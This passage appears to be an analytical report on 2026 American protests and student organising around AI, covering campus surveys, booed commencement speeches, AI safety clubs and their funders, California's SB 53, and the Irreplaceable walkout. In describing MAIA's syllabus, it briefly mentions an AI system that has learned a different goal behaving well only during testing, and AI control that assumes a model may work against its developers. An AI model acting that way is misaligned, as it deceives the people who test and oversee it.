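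CSU cites the 64% of students who say AI has helped them learn, while Lincoln and Kenney emphasize that over 85% of students worry about AI's long-term effects on society. Neither figure settles their dispute over whether CSU should pay for ChatGPT, because the researchers did not ask about that. Karroum reports that 56% of respondents to a student-run campus survey opposed CSU's adoption of AI, but she does not say how many people took part.

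The size of the CSU survey also does not guarantee that its results represent all students. About 17% of students responded, and they chose to do so. If 65% of respondents are sceptical, those sceptics make up 11% of all students. The true share could be anywhere from 11%, if no one who didn't respond is sceptical, to 94%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is plausible, but having more volunteers would not solve the problem unless they resembled everyone else. The university warns that the results may not be representative.

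### Cameras, graduation names and lesson plans

Students at Emory University in Atlanta campaigned against surveillance. Protesters told Capital B that the university has about 12 Flock Safety cameras around its campus and hospital. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and Flock's software reads the number plates so that police can search for a car. Organisers found that at least seven police departments could see Emory's data, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *‘Communities are watching’* (2026). They feared that some of it would reach Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Jack McKee, a law student who leads the Emory Free Speech Forum, said the danger was real because Atlanta police had already searched Flock's database on ICE's behalf, as Atlanta Civic Circle (2026) reports.

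On 10 April students, academics and other staff delivered a petition asking Emory to remove the cameras. The coalition included a free speech group, a climate group, a socialist group and a branch of the AAUP. It was still campaigning at the end of the month, according to The Emory Wheel's *DeFlock Emory protests against campus surveillance over safety concerns* (2026). Its demand was the clearest of any of these campaigns, and Emory could meet it without taking a position on AI in general.

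At Columbia University in New York, students and faculty protested in May 2026 against the use of an AI voice to read out graduates' names. The mathematician Michael Thaddeus asked whether anyone would want such a voice to officiate at a wedding or a relative's funeral. The protesters also demanded in a leaflet that Columbia disclose how much money it receives from AI companies, and recalled the university's part in developing the atomic bomb, according to Green Planet Monitor's *Columbia University Students & Faculty Resist*. Columbia, which had first used the AI voice in 2025, still used it in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026). A petition by students at Hofstra University, also in New York, gathered 627 signatures but also failed, according to a student columnist in The Hofstra Chronicle.

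ThePrint also reports protests at Northeastern University in Boston, where students demanded their tuition fees back after discovering that some teachers were planning lessons with AI. No other account confirms these protests. The story resembles a 2025 case in which one Northeastern student, Ella Stapleton, asked for about $8,000 back after finding traces of ChatGPT in a professor's lecture notes. The university refused. ThePrint may have misreported her complaint as a protest by many students.

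### The booed speeches of May 2026

The most widely seen student protests of the year were unplanned. On 8 May Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, told graduates at the University of Central Florida that "the rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution". They booed, and she turned to ask the people behind her what had happened. When she then said that AI had not been a factor in their lives a few years earlier, they cheered. Caulfield took this as a sign that the topic was "bipolar", although the cheers for life before AI expressed the same opinion as the boos.

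The next day Scott Borchetta, who runs a record company, told graduates at Middle Tennessee State University that "AI is rewriting production as we sit here". When the booing began, he said, "Deal with it," and told them to make the tool work for them.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke to about 10,000 graduates at the University of Arizona on 15 May. According to an Associated Press report on WTOP, the booing grew as he said that AI would touch "every profession, every classroom, every hospital". Schmidt told the graduates that he could hear them and called their fears rational. NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) reports that they booed again when he said that AI would certainly shape the world and that their only choice was whether to help shape AI.

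Some of the anger at Arizona was about Schmidt himself. His name appears in the Epstein files, the records of investigations into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it had made him a controversial choice before he spoke. People in the crowd shouted "Epstein files!" at him. Olivia Malone, a graduate on her way to law school, complained that her teachers had discouraged students from using AI and penalised those who did, and then the university invited a champion of AI to address them. She compared the speech to a very long advertisement for Gemini, Google's chatbot.

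Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had a much better reception at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on the same weekend as the Florida speech. His advice was close to Borchetta's: AI was unlikely to replace the graduates, but someone who used it better might. A Bloomberg columnist, in an article carried by Mint (2026), suggests two reasons why the graduates didn't boo. Huang began by telling them that AI had started at Carnegie Mellon, which got a big cheer. The university's graduates also earn a median of more than $100,000 a year early in their careers, about twice as much as those from Central Florida, so they may feel less threatened. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only two universities, and nobody asked either crowd why they reacted as they did.

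Clips of these speeches spread widely, but they are weak evidence of what a graduating class thinks. If one in ten of the 10,000 graduates at Schmidt's speech had booed, those 1,000 people could easily have sounded like the whole stadium on a recording. Graduates who agreed with him or had stopped listening would have made no noise. Listeners also cannot tell from a recording whether boos came from graduates or their relatives, or whether they were aimed at AI or at Schmidt himself. At Marquette University in Milwaukee, where students had petitioned against a speaker from the software company Adobe, the columnist heard only mild booing on the livestream, while a graduate at the ceremony told the Associated Press that she and the students around her had joined in.

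The clips that circulated are also a biased sample. The United States has nearly 4,000 colleges and universities, and the coverage in May concerned a handful of ceremonies. A video of a crowd booing a billionaire is more likely to be shared than one of polite applause. The recordings are better evidence of what provoked the students than of how common booing was. At Central Florida, Middle Tennessee and Arizona, the booing started when a wealthy speaker presented AI as a sweeping change already under way.

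### What young people tell pollsters

Polls are a better guide to how common these feelings are. In Gallup's recent survey of Generation Z (ages 14 to 29), about half used AI daily or weekly. Anger about AI had risen over the previous year, while excitement and hope had fallen. In the 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. The Associated Press reported both findings without giving sample sizes or the size of the changes in Gallup's survey.

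In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of Americans of all ages, 81% of Generation Z respondents said that AI would reduce job opportunities, making them the most pessimistic generation. They were only part of the sample. If 150 of the respondents were from Generation Z, for example, the margin of error for that group would be about six percentage points, which would still leave a large majority expecting fewer jobs.

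These figures make the CSU survey more credible. Its 82% of students who worry about job security is close to Quinnipiac's 81%. Its 53% who use AI regularly is close to the 57% of American college students who a Gallup and Lumina Foundation study found use it for coursework at least weekly. The questions are not identical, but CSU's volunteers seem fairly similar to other young people.

Students can use AI heavily while growing angrier about it and wishing nobody used it, because a student who gives it up alone may fall behind. Yagmur Wernimont, a Cal Poly San Luis Obispo student who thinks AI is "making us dumber", told CalMatters that she fell behind while a classmate got full marks on an assignment with ChatGPT's help. Employers add to the pressure. A Marquette graduate who had applied for about 30 jobs said many of the advertisements asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", although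 most of her classes had banned it. Unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in about twelve years.

### How often extinction comes up

The table lists the complaints that students made in seven campaigns. It leaves out Northeastern, because there is too little evidence, and the protests at graduation speeches, because most of the crowd gave no reasons.

| Campaign | Jobs | Learning | War or surveillance | Environment | Extinction or loss of control |
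|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal State Student Association's paper, February | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Emory, April | no | no | yes | no | no |
| San José State, April | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Chico State, April | no | yes | unclear | yes | no |
| CSU student groups' joint letter, spring | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Columbia, May | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| San Diego State, October | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

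Extinction does not come up in any of the seven. War or surveillance comes up in at least six, more often than jobs, even though jobs dominate the polls. (At Chico, one student was concerned about how OpenAI let people use its services overseas, which may have been a reference to war.) CSU's summary of its survey has no result on extinction either. The closest reference in Lincoln and Kenney's article is a quotation from a political scientist who calls AI the "most existential challenge to academia".

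The organisers' earlier causes explain much of this pattern. Students for a Democratic Society was already campaigning against arms suppliers, and the groups at Emory included supporters of climate action and Palestinian rights. Reporters also quote only a few people from any crowd, so some protesters may have feared extinction without saying so. But none of these campaigns asked for a pause in AI development. If all of them had won, the universities would have bought less AI, removed some cameras and hired people to read out names, but OpenAI could still have trained its next model as planned.

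## University AI safety groups and student lobbying

Hundreds of students have joined AI safety clubs out of fear that AI could cause human extinction, a concern that was missing from the campus protests. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) describes itself as "an MIT club for people worried about human extinction due to AI". These clubs teach beginners, help some of them get into research, and hope they will go on to work full-time in AI safety. Stanford AI Alignment says it wants to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers in AI safety".

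MAIA and its sister group at Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), both began in 2022. The Harvard group had 35 members in March 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson. MAIA says it now has more than 300 active members but doesn't define "active".

### From a reading course to a research job

MAIA's introductory course lasts eight weeks. During term, about ten students and two facilitators meet for two hours a week over a free dinner, with no homework, according to MAIA's *Get Involved*. Applicants need no background in AI, and MIT students get preference.

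MAIA's spring 2026 syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with the basics of machine learning and the speed of AI progress, followed by two weeks on how training can go wrong. Outer alignment concerns the goal that developers set. A system can score well on that goal as written and still not do what they wanted. Inner alignment concerns the goal that the system actually learns, which may differ from the one its developers intended. A system that has learned a different goal might behave well only during testing.

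The fourth week covers threats such as bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and AI systems that seek power. Possible remedies follow, including AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model on the assumption that it may be working against its developers, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The seventh week covers law and policy, including liability and American limits on chip exports to China, and the last covers research and careers. Job losses, pollution and surveillance, the subjects of many student protests, are not among the topics, and neither is protest itself.

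Harvard's policy course also takes two hours a week and includes a meal. In the past it has had more than 100 applicants and accepted about half of them, according to AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*.

Students who finish MAIA's course can apply for membership, which gives them 24-hour access to an office, computing power and discussions with researchers. A bootcamp between terms teaches them to reproduce published experiments. Many then apply to SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs them with a professional researcher. It runs for three months at 5 to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. That adds up to roughly 65 to 260 hours, far more than the reading course takes.

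SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos, the non-profit that runs it. Kairos expected to accept "well over 500" people, or more than one applicant in 12. Many applicants said that recent events such as the attack on Hugging Face had prompted their interest, so the news that increased PauseAI's sign-ups also led people to apply to do research.

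MAIA's former members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and non-profits such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Gabriel Wu once directed the Harvard group and is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. He also mentors newcomers through MATS, a research fellowship that trains people for such jobs.

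### Support bodies and their results

Kairos also supports the groups themselves. Its Pathfinder fellowship pays for speakers, computing and pizza, and pairs each student organiser with an experienced one. In autumn 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, and it now supports more than 100 organisers each semester. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Kairos had grown from three staff in January to 12 by the time of the announcement.

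BlueDot Impact teaches similar material online, free to anyone. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, had 400 participants in its first course in 2022, and has now trained more than 10,000 people. It has raised $71 million and given out $12.6 million in grants, many of them to people changing careers or starting projects.

It is hard to tell how many of these students would have entered AI safety anyway. Kairos found about 80 past participants who now work full-time at core AI safety organisations, using an AI agent to search and checking each result by hand. It believes it can take credit for many of them, because they had dealt with no other programme and because its surveys before and after each course support this. But Kairos picks applicants who already care about the subject, and it did not compare them with similar applicants it had rejected.

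BlueDot Impact makes a much larger claim, that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, yet BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people worldwide are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot supplied a large part of the whole field, or it counts roles that Kairos would not, or many of the 10,000 never graduated. In an earlier job advertisement, BlueDot said that "hundreds" of its graduates were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

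Supporters of the groups also cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups as a career influence more often than anything else. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, use it to argue for more groups. The survey left out everyone who lost interest, so it cannot show what share of group members enter the field.

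### Who gets in, who pays and where they go

Chin and Rodskog count AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. With money from Kairos, they are looking for students to start groups at another 36 universities and colleges. This partly answers the complaint that the field recruits from a few elite campuses, but most of the 36 are selective institutions, such as Duke, Williams and Johns Hopkins, and none is a California State University campus. The founders say that they had to prioritize because their staff was limited, and that they welcome referrals from anywhere. BlueDot's free courses and MAIA's online summer course also reach people outside these universities.

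The groups also share reading lists. Harvard's group adapted its introductory course from BlueDot's, according to an older guide for organisers that it wrote when it was called HAIST. Berkeley's group, BASIS, took its policy course from Harvard's. Sharing material can help a new group start quickly, but it also means that students at different universities learn much the same view of which risks matter.

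Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which funds both MAIA and Kairos, an organisation that supports the groups. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it reported giving $612,470 for MAIA's running costs and office. Its *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) records a grant of about $5 million over two years, equal to the total BlueDot says it raised in 2024. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding this work, a student could lose the club, the research programme and the career grant at about the same time.

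Coefficient Giving also influences what these organisations do. Kairos thanks it for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. The funder has long had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. An effective altruism website lists "increased engagement with EA" as one of the *Pathfinder Fellowship*'s routes to impact.

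When Open Philanthropy handed its grants for student organisers over to Kairos in 2025, Covarrubias and Topaz argued in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) that a smaller organisation could give more tailored support. That may be true, but most of the money still comes from Open Philanthropy.

The path into AI companies is the hardest part to defend to protesters. A commenter on Kairos's funding announcement asked how Kairos would ensure that the people it trains don't help those companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group, and doesn't work for Kairos, replied that so few people work on safety that a programme would be worthwhile even if it accidentally produced one capabilities researcher (someone who makes models more powerful) for every safety researcher.

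Suppose the industry has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and the programmes add ten of each. Safety researchers then make up 10.8% of the total instead of 10%, which supports the organiser's argument. The commenter, however, imagined that companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers to keep up their current speed. Plenty of people want the well-paid capabilities jobs, so 110 safety researchers would let the companies employ 990 capabilities researchers, 10% more than before, and the programmes would have sped up the race.

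Which of them is right depends on whether a shortage of safety researchers is slowing the companies down. The commenter's worry applies more to work that makes a model reliable enough to sell than to work at METR that finds a model is dangerous. The organiser added that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, supports policy work, and gets people to consider whether they should work for the companies at all. The commenter was not satisfied and wanted a serious programme to encourage people to quit if they come to think their jobs are making matters worse.

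### Encode and California's SB 53

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, when she was 15. Like many ethics campaigners, she first worried that courts and other institutions would trust unreliable AI. Friends failed to persuade her that powerful AI was a greater danger. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out during her first year at university and she began using such systems every day.

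Encode began with unpaid volunteers from schools and colleges. They could flood a member of Congress with phone calls, but Revanur found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes", as she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in May 2026. She also doubted that she could honestly claim to speak for the public, whose views on AI are varied and often vague. Encode now has ten staff, most of them in Washington. It takes money from foundations and individuals, including the Future of Life Institute, but not from corporations or executives at the top AI companies. A student founded Encode, but it had become a professional lobby by the time AI News' *California’s new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don’t have to* (2025) called it "youth-led".

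Encode's best-known success took two attempts. In California an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill and join the negotiations over its text. In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate frontier models. Revanur testified for it twice, and Encode helped win over trade unions and Hollywood actors. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative.

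Wiener and Encode tried again in 2025 with SB 53. At first the bill only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing centre. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), nobody registered opposition in time for its April hearing, and the Senate later passed it 37–0. In June Newsom's experts recommended that companies be more open about safety, and in July Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode (2025) described these duties as promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. The overlap made it awkward for the companies to object, but it also meant that the bill required little new of them.

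Business groups still objected, and legislators had made several concessions by September. The table draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | Before the concessions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | from 2030 | none |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
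| Whistleblower protection for contractors | yes | no |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | public | confidential summaries for the state |
| Local regulation of frontier models | allowed | barred |

During the negotiations, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI called the subpoena routine. Revanur saw it as possible intimidation and worried that it would expose Encode's private conversations with legislators. But she said publicly that OpenAI's concern about collusion was reasonable, because she expected to negotiate with the company over every future state bill.

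Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and to follow those plans. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no safety standard that the plans must meet, and it doesn't require any company to stop training a model.

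Revanur says Encode negotiated hard to keep the rules on models that companies use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. The committee's analysis confirms that those rules survived in weaker form, but it doesn't show who saved them. Qureshi suggested that the bill passed because it was mild and politicians had become more worried about AI. Revanur agreed that both helped, but argued that the failed bill of 2024 had built the coalition and led Newsom to appoint his experts. The order of events fits her account, but Encode was one of three sponsors, and Anthropic also supported the bill.

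A weak law could also encourage other states to settle for equally weak ones. Illinois, however, has since passed a stronger law, with Encode's help and OpenAI's support, that requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices.

A law that Encode sponsored bars local rules, a provision that has had less attention. It may prevent San Francisco from stopping the companies based there, which Stop the AI Race and Stop AI both want the city to do.

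### Whether safety students protest

There is little evidence that university AI safety groups attend protests. MAIA advertises courses, retreats, hackathons and talks, but no marches. Students from Georgia Tech's group went to Capitol Hill to show the security risks of language models.

Aleesa Carbo, the student who spoke to a reporter at the July 2026 march in San Francisco, is an exception. She was a MATS fellow, training for the same kind of career as many group members. According to Hindustan Times, she supported the technology's potential but worried that companies were racing to release models that even their own researchers did not fully understand. She studies at Johns Hopkins, which is on Chin and Rodskog's list of universities without a group, so she probably did not come to the subject through one.

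The groups have contact with the protest movement. Nate Soares, who marched with Stop the AI Race in March, has spoken at MAIA, whose faculty adviser is Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Kairos reports that more of its participants are getting involved in politics, for example by canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety. Others have dropped out of university to work on AI safety full-time.

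Career plans may explain why so few club members have been seen at marches. A student who hopes to work on safety at OpenAI or Anthropic has a reason not to protest outside their offices, and the courses teach that research and policy jobs are the way to help. However, no student has publicly given this reason for staying away, and some may have marched without telling a reporter which club they belonged to.

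## The national walkout to freeze AI, 20 October 2026

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, a new organisation called Irreplaceable tried to bring students, workers and safety campaigners together in a national walkout for a freeze on AI development. The students who fought over university contracts and cameras that year did not call for a halt to AI development, and reporters rarely met members of AI safety clubs at the marches that called for one.

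Irreplaceable had launched less than eight weeks earlier, on 28 August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labour unions founded the group. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, the most hostile account of the group, adds that some founders came from the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organisation, and 350.org, which campaigns against fossil fuels.

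The group sums up its programme as "a say, a stake, a slowdown". Irreplaceable explains the say as ordinary Americans deciding how and where AI is used, and the stake as an economy that works for everyone, not only AI companies. The slowdown means preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, which is a ban on one kind of system and much stronger than the word "slowdown" suggests.

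Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a timetable:

| Year | What Irreplaceable wants to do |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Recruit people who are angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children |
| 2027 | Agree on a federal programme with unions and with consumer, child safety and climate groups |
| 2028 | Get politicians to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown before the elections |
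| 2029 | Push a new president and Congress to pass a law in their first hundred days |
| 2030 | Have binding rules on the books by 1 January |

The last two steps are very close together. A president who takes office in late January 2029 would have about eleven months to sign a law and have federal agencies write the rules, and agencies often need longer than that for the rules alone. The timetable also introduces catastrophe late. The complaints that Irreplaceable lists for 2026 are all about everyday life, and "catastrophic risk" first appears under 2029, as something the law should prevent.

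### Organisers, creators and partners

Irreplaceable wanted walkouts at more than 100 colleges. It offered organisers $2,000 a week, according to Protos, to each look after about a dozen large campuses, contact students in bulk, find political partners and run a programme for online creators. Covering 100 colleges would take eight or nine organisers. Paying nine for seven weeks would cost $126,000, roughly what PauseAI's British branch spends in a year.

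Safety groups had paid for online content before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since opening a "digital media accelerator" the previous year, and that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some creators who have worked with the movement post mostly about other subjects, so their followers may never have looked for news about AI.

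Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners. Stop the AI Race, David Krueger's group Evitable and a grassroots group called Humans in Control campaign mainly about AI. Most of the others already had members and causes of their own. They include the union National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, the consumer group Public Citizen, Women's March, and Schools Drop ICE. Irreplaceable had 53 days to organize the walkout, and mobilizing these groups' existing members is much faster than recruiting new ones.

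The coalition covers many subjects but is not politically broad. None of its 18 members is recognisably conservative, and Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that most Democratic candidates use. By contrast, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Irreplaceable needs votes in Congress by 2029 and cannot know which party will control it.

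### What would end the freeze

The freeze had no fixed length. According to WTXL, a Florida television station, organisers wanted companies to pause new AI development until ordinary people had more influence over its use, a share of the wealth it creates, and better protection from its dangers. Congress would have to satisfy all three conditions before companies could resume.

Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, based on information from Irreplaceable, describes a weaker demand. The freeze would last until the public had a voice in how companies develop and deploy AI, and the economic stake and the safeguards were additional demands. Congress could end that freeze within months by setting up a public review board, but it would struggle to determine when the public's share of the benefits was large enough to end the stronger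 one.

Organisers gave reporters no definition of "AI development". PauseAI's proposal sets thresholds for model size and training computing power above which its pause would apply. A regulator applying Irreplaceable's demand would first have to decide whether it covered software that reads medical scans, or a small update to an existing chatbot.

Irreplaceable's own plan would have its rules in law in January 2030. If a freeze had begun on the day of the walkout and lasted until then, it would have stopped companies' work for more than three years. The plan contains no freeze, so companies could carry on until the law passes. For campaigners who think a catastrophe could come before 2030, the walkout's demand is more urgent than the plan's rules, but the plan does not explain how to win a freeze.

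### The walkout at six sites

Reporters covered the walkout mostly as a local story. In the days before the walkout, Boston 25 News (2026) reported that organisers expected students from seven colleges and universities at a rally outside the Massachusetts State House. The seven it named included MIT and Harvard, which have two of the best-known AI safety clubs. On the day, the station reported "some students" walking out of "Boston area colleges, like Northeastern". Denver7 covered two of the three walkouts in Colorado.

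| Site | Attendance a reporter gave | Local complaint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | none | jobs, privacy, safety, screens in schools | Boston 25 News |
| Howard University, Washington | none (advance notice only) | data centres, according to the headline | Fox 5 DC |
| Florida A&M University | none | surveillance, and AI that rejects job applicants | WTXL |
| Colorado School of Mines, Golden | none | cheating, climate, coding jobs | Denver7 |
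| Denver | none | data centres in Colorado | Denver7 |
| San Francisco | about two dozen | data centres' water use, the power of technology companies | KQED |

Nobody seems to have published a national attendance figure, and even the number of sites is uncertain. KQED counted 50 "cities and college campuses", Fox 5 DC expected students from more than 50 campuses, and WTXL expected more than 50 locations. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relays a report by the French broadcaster France 24, reports protests in more than 50 cities. These numbers probably all come from a single figure that organisers gave out beforehand, since at least two of them date from before the protests or describe what organisers expected.

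Fifty is half of Irreplaceable's target, and the number of colleges may have been lower still. The Denver rally took place outside the state's Public Utilities Commission and the San Francisco one outside OpenAI, so if the 50 includes places like these, fewer than 50 colleges took part. Students in Golden also gave speeches and made posters before heading to the Denver rally, so adding up attendance at each site would count them twice.

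San Francisco was the only listed site with a count, and it may not have been typical, so the total turnout is uncertain. Fifty sites would have drawn 1,200 people at an average of 24 each, or 10,000 at an average of 200, and the actual total could fall outside that range. A separate march at San Diego State the same day, against the university's contract with OpenAI, drew a few dozen people, according to KPBS.

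Two dozen people is a poor turnout outside the headquarters of the most famous AI company. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, one of the partner groups, spoke there. His group brought about 150 people to the same company in November, but that march was on a Saturday, while a walkout has to take place when people are supposed to be somewhere else. The San Francisco rally was also in the city rather than on a campus, and an office worker risks more by walking out than a student does by missing a lecture.

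A walkout at a Connecticut school did much better a few weeks later, with no national campaign behind it. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) reported that nearly 200 students walked out of the Educational Center for the Arts in New Haven in November. The school had used AI to make a poster celebrating one of its students, Gabriel, who had hoped that an arts school would be his "escape from AI". He and a classmate, Ash Emka, planned a petition and then the walkout. Emka, a poet, feared that companies would train models on her work, and also mentioned data centres and drinking water.

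The New Haven students knew one another and were all in one building. They wanted the school to let its own art students make the posters, a request it could grant the same afternoon. The school scheduled an assembly for that day, where an administrator led the students in a discussion of the pros and cons of AI. Emka said nobody had told them that the administrator's job included promoting AI. The principal supported the students' right to express an opinion but marked them absent.

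### One demand for many complaints

Much of Irreplaceable's walkout page is made up of warnings from people at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". But none of the protesters whom reporters quoted in Boston, Florida or Colorado mentioned extinction. Adriana Clanton, who walked out at Florida A&M, was worried about employers whose software rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them. Genevieve Morrison, who organised the walkout at the School of Mines, talked about classmates who use AI in tests "with impunity" and computer engineers who may not find jobs when they graduate. In Boston, the president of the state's largest teachers' union asked for "schools, not screens".

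Safety campaigners have good reasons to want such allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd at Stop the AI Race's march in March 2026 as mostly men, "very earnest, and nearly all white", and small enough to fit into a couple of train carriages. It argues that a broader base may be the only way the field can get what it wants. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* makes the same point about numbers and adds that organisers have found it much easier to mobilise people against a local data centre.

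There is also experimental evidence for this. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. People who say they are willing to act may not turn up, and Americans may respond differently, but the result suggests that an organiser who wants a large crowd should begin with a different harm.

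Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares AI with climate change, where people who disagree about almost everything else share the goal of limiting global warming. The article finds little in common between striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence. Irreplaceable proposed the freeze as their common goal.

The freeze would address some of their complaints much better than others. Halting the development of new models would directly address the fear of losing control of a future system. It might also reduce demand for new data centres, though companies would still need buildings to run their existing models. It would not affect hiring software that employers have already bought or stop students from cheating with the current ChatGPT. For Clanton and Morrison, the useful part of the programme is the demand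 for a say in AI, meaning rules on how people use it, and Congress could write those rules without a freeze.

The demand also changed as it reached the public. Fox 5 DC reported a freeze on data centres in its headline but a freeze on AI development in the article. John Henry Williams, who organised the Denver rally, asked for "a freeze on AI" and in the next sentence for a statewide moratorium, with guardrails on data centres. Colorado can restrict construction within the state, but OpenAI could still train models elsewhere in the country. Irreplaceable may have lost some people like the novelist Robin Sloan, who had joined the July march because it made one precise demand.

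Suppose 1,000 people join a walkout: 400 because of data centres, 300 because of jobs, 200 because of surveillance and 100 because of the risk of extinction. If the state then bans new data centres, the first 400 may go home. The remaining 600 are still six times as many as the safety campaigners could have brought on their own, so the coalition has helped them. But a politician can satisfy another 500 by offering retraining and a privacy law, which leaves only the 100 who wanted to halt frontier development. A broad coalition helps safety campaigners most if the other groups come to share their concern while working with them, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

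Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks building a movement is a mistake and warns that safety advocates are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. A nurses' union answers to its own members and will decide for itself which compromise to accept. Safety campaigners who want a large movement have to accept that risk. Irreplaceable's plan postpones the problem by leaving negotiations over a shared programme until 2027, a year after the coalition marched behind one.

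### The charge of astroturfing

Protos calls the walkout "ostensibly grassroots" and quotes an unnamed sceptic who described it as astroturfing. It also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster who once supported effective altruism, but he has no known connection with Irreplaceable. Protos's other evidence warrants closer examination.

The figure of $2,000 a week comes from Protos's summary of a job description, and no other source confirms it. Irreplaceable has since said on its careers form that it is not actively hiring, but it clearly employed professionals. It is very likely the unnamed AI advocacy organisation that advertised for an *Organizing Director* at $150,000 to $175,000 a year. That organisation was due to launch publicly in late summer 2026, which fits, and it wanted to "amplify everyday voices", a phrase Irreplaceable also uses on its careers form.

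Protos is right that the public does not know who funds the campaign. It found that Irreplaceable's privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors. American campaigns often pair a charity with a lobbying organisation under names like these, and the law generally does not require either to publish its donors. The secrecy is therefore ordinary, but it is still a weakness for a group that complains that a few rich people are making decisions for everybody else.

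The third claim concerns the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. According to Protos, The Atlantic identified Jeremy Ornstein, the Irreplaceable strategist who led the San Francisco rally, as working for the Center at the same time. Protos also cites an AI safety fellowship that introduced Ornstein as a new member the day before the launch and said Irreplaceable had originated from the Center. The fellowship's statement is fairly strong evidence because it was welcoming Ornstein and had no reason to invent an embarrassing connection. The statement does not show that the Center still directs or pays for Irreplaceable.

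Irreplaceable does not mention the Center on its home page or in its plan. It describes itself as "everyday Americans, coming together to take our future back." Protos prints no reply from the group, which does not seem to have answered the charge elsewhere.

The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, has made a similar accusation about another organisation. Its article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that two Center for AI Safety employees set up Humans First, a campaign aimed at the political right, without publicising where they worked. The newsletter is openly partisan, and its claim that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle" goes far beyond its evidence about who registered the company. If it is right about the staff, people from one safety organisation helped to start separate movements for the left and the right. That would be a sensible way to win votes from both parties, but the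 organisers would also have good reason to tell their supporters about it.

A protest can be genuine even if its organisers are paid. Trade unions have long employed people to sign up members, and so did the civil rights movement. A campaign fakes its support when it invents signatures, pays people to pose as protesters, or hides from participants whom they are working for. There is no evidence that Irreplaceable did either of the first two. The students at Florida A&M organised with Dream Defenders, a Florida civil rights group with its own reasons to worry about surveillance, and Morrison led the walkout on the campus where she was a final-year student. The turnout of only about two dozen people in San Francisco also suggests that the campaign did not hire a crowd.

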